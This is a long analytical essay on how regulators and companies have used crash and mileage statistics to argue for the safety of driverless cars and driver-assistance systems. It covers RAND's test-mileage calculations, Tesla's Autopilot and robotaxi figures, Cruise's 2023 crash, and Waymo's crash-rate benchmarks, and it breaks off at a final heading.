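Testing driverless cars against a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

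By 2015, developers were already presenting results from test driving to Congress. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Average human drivers would have about a 98.6% chance of driving that far without killing anyone, so the absence of deaths was almost worthless as evidence of how often the cars would kill people.

The problem is worse for a car that is only slightly safer than a person, which is the kind *The Enemy of Good* argues for releasing. Such a car would still kill people, so it could not be expected to pass a test that allows no deaths. Kalra and Paddock's method for comparing two death rates implies that a car 10% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 22 billion miles for a 50% chance of proving it. Our 100 cars would take about a thousand years to drive that far. A regulator who adopted the 10% standard could not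 check it by test driving before release, and RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted method for checking it before release.

Less serious outcomes are easier to measure because they happen more often. Police reports recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. In practice some injuries will occur, so more miles are needed, but a working fleet can reach useful totals within a few years. The results don't show whether the cars would cause fewer deaths, since a car could have fewer minor collisions and still make rare, fatal mistakes.

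Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the tester knows nothing about the car except its mileage. A safety researcher criticises this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list message. Engineers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the researcher and colleagues studied how much test miles add to the confidence those precautions already provide. This is more realistic, but it works only if the earlier evidence is good. The researcher also complains that people still claim great safety on far too little evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommended new test methods, along with regulations that officials could revise as they learned more.

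### Voluntary guidance and a bill that stalled

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Most of those standards were written with a human driver in mind, so a company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel may need an exemption. States license drivers and decide who may test driverless cars on their roads.

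In September 2016, under Rosekind, NHTSA published its first broad policy on automated vehicles. The agency asked companies to explain how they had dealt with a list of safety issues, but did not require them to answer. Chao's department issued a revised version a year later and kept it voluntary. Kalra thought this might "reflect uncertainty around what standards to apply, and how to test them".

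The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act the same month. The bill would have made exemptions easier to get, stopped states from setting their own performance standards for the vehicles, and required companies to submit safety assessments. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, in October 2017. Several senators objected that it did too little for safety, and the bill expired at the end of 2018 without a vote of the full Senate.

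The promise of saved lives was clearly part of the official case for restraint, since Rosekind made the argument and his agency's website gave safety as the main benefit. RAND's calculation can't explain the House vote, because RAND published it two months later. There were also other motives for restraint. Companies wanted one set of national rules instead of a different set in each state, and cities were competing to host their tests. Kalra's explanation is also persuasive, since an agency will struggle to write a binding standard for a machine it doesn't know how to test.

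### Arizona and the death of Elaine Herzberg

Arizona went further than Congress. Governor Doug Ducey issued an order in 2015 telling state agencies to support self-driving car testing. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona. Ducey welcomed them and complained that California's regulation was holding back innovation. His argument was mainly about business and technology, so Arizona's decision is weaker evidence that the promise of safety influenced officials than Rosekind's speech is.

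On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. According to IIHS, the software struggled to identify Herzberg, did not predict that she would cross in front of the car, and did not carry out the right manoeuvre to avoid her. Better perception alone would not have been enough to prevent her death, and IIHS was making the same point about automation in general.

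The National Transportation Safety Board found that the supervisor had been looking at her phone, and gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's lack of oversight. Uber had switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking system so that it wouldn't interfere with Uber's own software. An official who counted only the last human failure could have classified this crash as human error too.

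Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles before the fatal crash. Average human drivers would have had only a few percent chance of killing someone over that distance, though one death is too few to establish a rate. Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona about a week after the death. The crash also gave a concrete example to senators who already objected to the AV START Act.

### Compulsory crash reports from 2021

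In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driverless systems and driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises. The order did not require companies to get approval before releasing a system, so it did not delay releases. The reports gave regulators a way to notice dangerous patterns and open investigations.

The crash reports can't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, because NHTSA did not require companies to report mileage along with crashes. Fifty crashes over one million miles is 100 times the rate of 50 crashes over 100 million miles. Anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the mileage elsewhere, often from the company itself.

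In April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a framework that kept crash reporting but reduced some of the paperwork, and extended an exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States. House members revived the SELF DRIVE Act in early 2026, again to set national rules and make exemptions easier. Duffy listed safety among his aims but also described a race with China over innovation. Competition with China would be a reason to release the cars quickly even if they were no safer than human drivers.

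## Tesla's safety claims for Autopilot and its robotaxis

RAND's model covered driverless cars that were not yet on sale, but Tesla was already selling Autopilot, a driver-assistance system it had released in October 2015. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that holding such technology back was immoral, and he soon made the same argument against journalists who criticised it.

### "Morally reprehensible" to delay

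In *Master Plan, Part Deux* (July 2016), Musk wrote that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already significantly safer than a person driving alone. He concluded that holding the system back merely to avoid bad publicity or legal liability would be "morally reprehensible". He said Tesla would keep calling Autopilot a "beta" until it was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle, but gave no date and did not define "safer".

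On a press call that October, Musk complained that reporters covered a handful of Autopilot crashes and ignored the 1.2 million people who die each year in ordinary crashes. He told them that if a negative article dissuaded people from using an autonomous vehicle, "you're killing people" (full exchange in Carmichael, *Elon Musk*).

Throughout this period, federal officials were investigating the death of a driver whose Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway on 7 May 2016. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but neither the driver nor the automatic emergency brakes reacted. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 June 2016 and closed it on 19 January 2017. Fehrenbacher (2016), in *Elon Musk's Master Plan Draws Fans and Skeptics Alike*, pointed out that Musk's plan did not discuss the crash.

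Musk's written argument condemned delay over fear of bad publicity or lawsuits, but did not rule out delay to collect evidence. His remark to reporters made no such allowance. It implied that even an accurate article could count as killing people if it discouraged readers from using the cars, so the cars' supposed safety became a reason not to question whether they were safe.

The remark has a serious argument behind it. If the cars are safer, and vivid coverage of rare crashes makes people fear them more than the evidence warrants, some readers will keep driving themselves and die in crashes the software would have avoided. Carmichael adds that a reader may stay afraid after the technology has improved, even if the article was accurate when it appeared.

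But Gizmodo objected at the time that the argument assumes the cars are safer. Reporters were trying to find out whether they were. No Tesla on sale in 2016 was autonomous. Autopilot needed constant supervision, so an article about the Florida crash could also have saved lives by persuading owners to watch the road.

The phrase "when used correctly" also biases the comparison in Autopilot's favor, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A fair record for Autopilot would include owners who misuse it.

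### One death in 230 million miles

Musk said on the call that the technology was already at least twice as safe as people. The electric-car website Electrek reached the same figure by comparing one confirmed death in 230 million Autopilot miles with one death per 89 million miles on US roads.

One death is too few to support that conclusion. At the national rate, 230 million miles would produce about 2.6 deaths on average. The chance of seeing one or none would be

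e^(−2.6) × (1 + 2.6) ≈ 0.27.

A system exactly as deadly as the average driver would therefore have had a record this good about a quarter of the time. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith had no objection to Musk's plan, but said Tesla needed to share more of the data behind its conclusions in other contexts (Stanford CIS's *Tesla's Master Plan 2.0*).

### The 40% finding and the missing miles

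NHTSA's report on the Florida crash compared the rate of airbag-deployment crashes before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. The rate fell by almost 40%, and Tesla promoted the result (Insurance Journal, 2019). A footnote explained that the rates covered all driving, including the miles when Autopilot was off.

NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis company in Maryland, requested them in February 2017 and sued when no decision had come by late June. In July the agency told the company it had refused the request, saying disclosure was likely to harm Tesla's competitive position. The company received the data in November 2018, 641 days after its request, and published its reanalysis in February 2019 in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance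 System*.

To calculate crash rates before and after Autosteer, NHTSA needed each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla's data lacked that figure for most of the cars that had been driven before installation. For 8,881 cars, the data had one odometer reading from before installation and a higher one from after it, and NHTSA left out the miles in between. Another 14,260 cars had only the later reading. NHTSA counted 15 crashes that these cars had before installation but none of the miles they had driven by then, which made driving without Autosteer look more dangerous than it was.

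Only 5,714 cars had complete records, and among them the result reversed.

| | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,781 cars, by NHTSA's method | 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles (1.33 per million) | 192 crashes in 235.9 million miles (0.81 per million) | Down 39% |
| 5,714 cars with complete records | 32 crashes in 42.0 million miles (0.76 per million) | 64 crashes in 52.8 million miles (1.21 per million) | Up 59% |

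The improvement in the full data depends heavily on the missing miles. A rough correction removes the 18 earlier crashes with no matching mileage and divides the omitted miles of the 8,881 cars equally between "before" and "after". Both rates then come to about 0.72 crashes per million miles, so the improvement disappears.

The reanalysis does not prove that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The complete records cover only 13% of the cars, and Quality Control Systems Corp. said it could not judge whether those records were accurate. The records also exclude any car that was wrecked before receiving Autosteer, which may make the rate before Autosteer look too low. Using insurance data, the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer collision claims for Teslas with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in injury claims.

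NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the reanalysis (*Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*). By May 2018, the agency had already called its own calculation "cursory".

Quality Control Systems Corp. argued that the 40% claim had become a policy of tolerating Autopilot crashes. The evidence for this is limited. NHTSA said it closed its investigation because it had found no defect, and its written conclusion did not mention the 40% figure. But for two years the figure served as an official endorsement for Tesla, while the agency withheld the data outsiders needed to check it.

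### Why Tesla's miles per crash look so good

Tesla has since reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in use in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Company leaders have also said that a car using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, is "10x safer" than one driven by a person.

Road type can produce much of such a gap. Suppose software and people are equally safe, with one crash per 5 million miles on highways and one per million miles on city streets. If the software does 90% of its driving on highways and people do 40% of theirs there, then over 10 million miles

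software: 9/5 + 1/1 = 2.8 crashes

people: 4/5 + 6/1 = 6.8 crashes.

The software appears to have 59% fewer crashes, although it is no better on either kind of road.

Tesla's drivers and cars also differ from the American average. People who can afford a new Tesla are less likely to be teenagers, who crash unusually often. The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks some of the Tesla's safety equipment, as Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter to NHTSA published by Markey's office (2026).

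The senators' other objections concern what Tesla counts as a crash:

- Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, a broader group that includes many milder ones.
- It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, which catches more cases where a driver takes over from the software too late.
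- It relies on data that cars transmit automatically, so it may miss crashes violent enough to destroy the transmitter.

Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that the senators drew on a May 2026 Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla's statistics exaggerated the safety benefit about threefold. If so, a claimed tenfold advantage would be about threefold.

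Tesla replies that its best evidence compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually. It says it chose figures for crashes that involved towing because they are closest in severity to the crashes it tracks, and acknowledges that its estimate of the US average could be too high or too low. It also reports highway and other driving separately. Federal data do not allow the same split, so Tesla estimates the national figures from the pattern in its own cars.

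Comparing FSD with manual driving within Tesla's fleet is much better than comparing it with all American drivers, because this largely removes the difference in vehicle age and reduces the differences between owners. But drivers still choose when to use FSD, and if they turn it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as manual driving. Because a person supervises FSD, even a perfect comparison would only show how drivers perform with and without the software, not how the software would perform alone.

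### A recall, a verdict and a marketing case

In its 2017 report, NHTSA observed that Autopilot was meant for divided highways but that nothing stopped owners from using it on other roads. The agency accepted Tesla's warnings and its checks that drivers' hands were on the wheel as adequate.

The agency later changed its mind. In August 2021, it opened a new investigation after several Teslas on Autopilot had struck parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent the cars a software update with more warnings. Landes also mentions the recall in *Tesla's AI Trainers Won't Use the Self-Driving Tech They're Building*. In April 2024, NHTSA said that foreseeable misuse had apparently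 played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes, and began examining whether the update had worked.

In 2019, a Tesla driver in Key Largo bent down to look for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. On 1 August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The company said it would appeal. It also said the verdict would set back car safety and the development of life-saving technology, repeating Musk's argument from 2016.

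California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, a judge ruled that the marketing was deceptive and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. Instead, the department gave Tesla time to change its wording. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain, but it stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, and the department dropped the suspension in February 2026.

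These decisions undermine the condition "when used correctly", because regulators and the jury held Tesla partly responsible for how people could be expected to use the system. They do not settle whether Autopilot reduces crashes on average, since a product can save lives overall even if it has a defect that kills people or its maker describes it deceptively.

### Robotaxis, years late

Musk's 2016 plan also described a fleet of self-driving Teslas that anyone could hail, but gave no date. In April 2019, he predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. The service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a Tesla employee in the front of each. Within days, NHTSA was asking about videos of the cars breaking traffic laws (Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025)).

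In July 2025, Musk said that Tesla would probably offer rides to half the US population by the end of the year, but the company missed that date as well. Tesla began removing the employees on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company.

The driverless fleet then grew quickly. Tesla reported 380,000 miles without an employee in the car by late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that total included supervised trips (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

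### What the robotaxi crash reports show

Because federal crash reports come without mileage, outsiders have to combine them with Tesla's own announcements or charts.

| Period | Reported crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2025, employee in the car | 9 | 500,000 | 55,000 | Electrek |
| June 2025 to January 2026, employee in the car | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) |
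| January to September 2026, driverless | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 | Motorhead |

The first two rows overlap, and both flatter the software to some extent, because the employee could intervene and may have prevented other crashes.

American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, and the driverless rate is six times that. Estimates that include unreported collisions put the human rate at about one per 200,000 miles, which makes the driverless rate 2.4 times as high. The driverless rate is based on only 24 crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000, but even the lowest rate in that range is worse than either human rate.

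That still doesn't prove that the robotaxis drive worse than people. Companies must report crashes that another driver caused, as well as some minor bumps that a human driver would not report. The robotaxis also drive in cities, where collisions are more frequent than on the average American road.

On Tesla's figures, its robotaxis had about nine crashes in their first 400,000 driverless miles and 15 in the next 1.6 million, so the crash rate per mile fell by more than half. The numbers are small enough that luck may explain part of the fall. Motorhead argues that the cars are becoming less safe because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster.

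In July, Tesla's head of AI said that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Federal reports already listed several driverless crashes by then, and without a definition of "notable", nobody outside the company can test the claim.

Tesla was more specific in its first robotaxi safety report, in October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news item, the company counted no injuries and no airbag deployments in about 3.1 million miles. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. If both numbers were right, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to luck.

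Both are open to question. Motorhead's tally of federal reports includes a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. The human estimate is also high compared with the national rate RAND used. That rate, 77 police-reported injuries per 100 million miles, would produce about 2.4 injuries over that distance. City driving justifies a higher figure, but how much higher affects the strength of the evidence. If the correct number were 2.4, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 9% chance of injuring nobody.

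Motorhead found five crashes in which a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely, three of them after the service went driverless. In at least four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. In one filing, Tesla classified the event as a remote-operator collision (Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). A fair account of the service has to include these crashes, even if the remote drivers made mistakes, since they were driving because the software had got stuck.

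For months, Tesla also withheld the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information. The senators wrote that no other company regularly did so. The descriptions let outsiders distinguish a robotaxi that hit a cyclist from one that another car struck at a red light.

Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, has the least safety evidence. It has no steering wheel or pedals, and it had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but nobody can calculate its crash rate without a separate mileage figure. Musk's 2016 argument was about deaths, and even 10 million driverless miles would fall far short of the 275 million fatality-free miles that RAND's test requires.

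## Cruise and Waymo under California's regulators

Cruise and Waymo put driverless cars on the streets of San Francisco years before Tesla opened its robotaxi service. Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both promised that their cars would crash less often than people do, and both needed the same permits. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, the Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may charge passengers to ride in them, and cities cannot veto either decision.

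### "Humans are terrible drivers"

In July 2023, while the commission was considering whether to let both companies expand, Cruise bought full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". The text said Cruise's cars were designed to save lives and had 92% fewer collisions "as the primary contributor" than human drivers in comparable conditions.

The 92% figure came from Cruise's first million driverless miles. The comparison was with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, a more suitable baseline than a national average. But the figure covered only collisions that the Cruise car had mainly caused, so it depended on someone assigning blame for each one. When Cruise counted all collisions, the reduction was a little over 50%. The difference matters because a robotaxi that brakes without warning may contribute to a crash for which the driver behind gets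 most of the blame.

A million miles was far too few to support a claim about saving lives, and so were the 1.3 million miles that Google's test cars had driven by 2015.

### A permit over the city's objections

On 10 August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, including the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, who said the cars were not ready. Her department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year in which robotaxis got in firefighters' way, for instance by blocking a fire engine or driving into an emergency scene. Most of these incidents involved no collision, so they didn't affect the companies' crash rates.

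Commissioner John Reynolds said that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in the cars' potential to make the roads safer. He gave this expected benefit as a reason to go ahead, which is unusually direct evidence that a claim about future safety influenced a regulator. Other factors may also explain his vote. He had previously worked as a lawyer for Cruise, and the DMV, which has the main responsibility for vehicle safety, had already approved the cars.

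A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger write in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that the dragging probably injured her further.

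This crash probably would not have changed Cruise's 92% figure, because the human driver was the primary contributor. Cruise was right in its advertisement that people drive badly, as this driver had. But the Cruise car also failed in a way that few people would have, because a person who had just run someone over would normally get out and look before moving the car.

Cruise met regulators the next day. According to the DMV, the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped, and it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that employees had tried to play all of it, but a poor internet connection had interrupted some of the meetings. The firm also found that the employees had not mentioned the dragging to the officials and had decided to rely on the video to show it. Cruise also left the dragging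 out of its first written report to NHTSA.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over its incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

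General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money the service would need and growing competition. The crash had kept Cruise from running a driverless service for more than a year while Waymo expanded, but it was not the only cause of the closure.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or 841 fewer. Those two numbers are enough to recover the rest. Using the unrounded reduction of 82.12%,

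expected crashes: 841 / 0.8212 ≈ 1,024, or 3.8 per million miles

actual crashes: 1,024 − 841 = 183, or 0.7 per million miles.

The count covers all crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault, so it avoids the main weakness of Cruise's 92%.

Crashes at junctions account for nearly half of the difference. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, while human drivers would have had about 404. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo was usually the car in front.

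In a blog post of 24 September, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, assuming that each of the 841 crashes would have hurt at least one person. That estimate is reasonable only if human drivers would otherwise have covered all 271 million miles. Some passengers might have walked or taken a bus, and Waymo's cars also travel empty between rides. The crash rate still supports the claim that Waymo's cars are safer per mile.

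### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark of 3.8 crashes per million miles is an estimate, and most of the room for disagreement lies there. Waymo constructs it in four steps:

1. It takes police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi's record resembles that of one driver, so the second rate is the fair comparison.
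3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, whereas robotaxi companies must report every injury that anyone alleges.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense districts.

The correction in the third step accounts for about 330 of the 841 crashes separating Waymo's 183 from the expected 1,024. Without it, the expected number would be 0.68 × 1,024, or about 696, and Waymo's count would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Some correction is justified because the two sides report under different rules, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each city.

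The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but says nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo's advantage is large enough that this hardly weakens the conclusion. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average drivers, Waymo's cars would still have about 64% fewer than the careful drivers.

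Waymo's use of newer cars doesn't explain the result either. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, the robotaxis had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

### An independent count of the crashes

Waymo chose these methods, and its employees helped write the journal articles that describe them, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did one for IIHS, the insurers' research group. They used Waymo's published mileage but judged the crashes themselves, and drew their human crash rates from state police records and federal mileage data.

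The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and other companies. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the software switched off, and those that weren't real crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car, which left 736.

Most of these were still too minor to compare with police records. The researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a complaint of pain normally did not if the person then left the scene. Only 159 crashes, or 22%, counted as reportable,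 including the doubtful ones.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the 159 crashes, in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Allowing for chance, the reduction could plausibly be between 60% and 75%. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses agree less well about individual cities.

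| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: reduction | Teoh and colleagues: change in reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 3% more |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not studied |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 68% fewer |

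The Austin result in the last column means very little. Waymo's cars had two reportable crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9.

San Francisco matters much more, because it accounts for nearly 60% of the 841 crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. Unreported crashes explain a small part of the gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars drive most.

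Waymo's choice seems fairer, because robotaxis on crowded streets should not be compared with people driving in suburbs. With the lower San Francisco rate, however, the expected total falls from 1,024 to about 575, the number of crashes avoided from 841 to about 390, and the reduction from 82% to about 68%. Waymo's cars still do much better than people, but the count of 841 is less certain than the company's word "unequivocal" suggests.

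Teoh and colleagues' study has other limits. Judging crashes from short descriptions is subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. The researchers tried to err against the robotaxis by counting doubtful cases as reportable. They did not add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures, because they meant their test of whether a reasonable person would report a crash to account for those. Two of them had worked with Waymo employees on a published checklist for this kind of research, though the study's figures are available for anyone to recalculate.

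Neither analysis covers freeways. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Of the crashes with empty cars, 19% caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 45% of those with passengers. Empty cars can't explain the whole improvement, however, because the 68% figure includes crashes without injuries. Waymo also finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

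### What the data show about deaths

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS sample. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of also having no fatal crashes.

The larger data set is more informative but still isn't proof. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, and says its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. It combines deaths with serious injuries and reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. This implies about three crashes instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

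Therefore, at most about three of Waymo's crashes with a known outcome could have been fatal. At least one Waymo crash was fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. At the human rate in the IIHS study, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would still have three or fewer over that distance about 15% of the time.

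Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, the distance RAND calculated a test would need if no one died, but a fatal crash raises the required distance even when another driver caused it. Waymo's driving probably results in fewer deaths than human driving, given the evidence on serious injuries. The company also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations and chose the town.

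Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a different problem in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The company replies that recent miles make up most of the total. That reduces the problem, but an average over several years could still hide a new fault.

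### School buses, police officers and flooded roads

Some of Waymo's worst faults barely show up in crash statistics. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. The Austin school district documented 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped bus. One car paused, then drove on while a student was still crossing the street.

Waymo's cars generally recognised the school bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they stopped or began to stop, then moved off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded away its stop sign. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils were arriving and leaving, and Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply.

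Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 over vehicles driving past stopped school buses. A recall for a software fault usually means an update instead of a trip to a garage. Waymo believed that changes it had made by 17 November had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was complete (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

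People also pass school buses illegally, and neither Waymo nor the regulators have published a rate per mile for both human drivers and Waymo's cars, so Waymo's cars may do this less often. But the repeated failures show that a fault in shared software can put the same mistake into thousands of cars, and that the company may wrongly believe it has fixed it. An average rate would not show this difference from human drivers, who make their mistakes individually.

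Waymo cars have had similar trouble in emergencies. When a power cut switched off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, they stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Another Waymo was following a police officer's directions at a junction when it lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction and had a collision. Waymo finished a software update for this on 6 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

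Waymo's cars could also slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. According to NHTSA, the company responded in April 2026 by restricting where the cars could go in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

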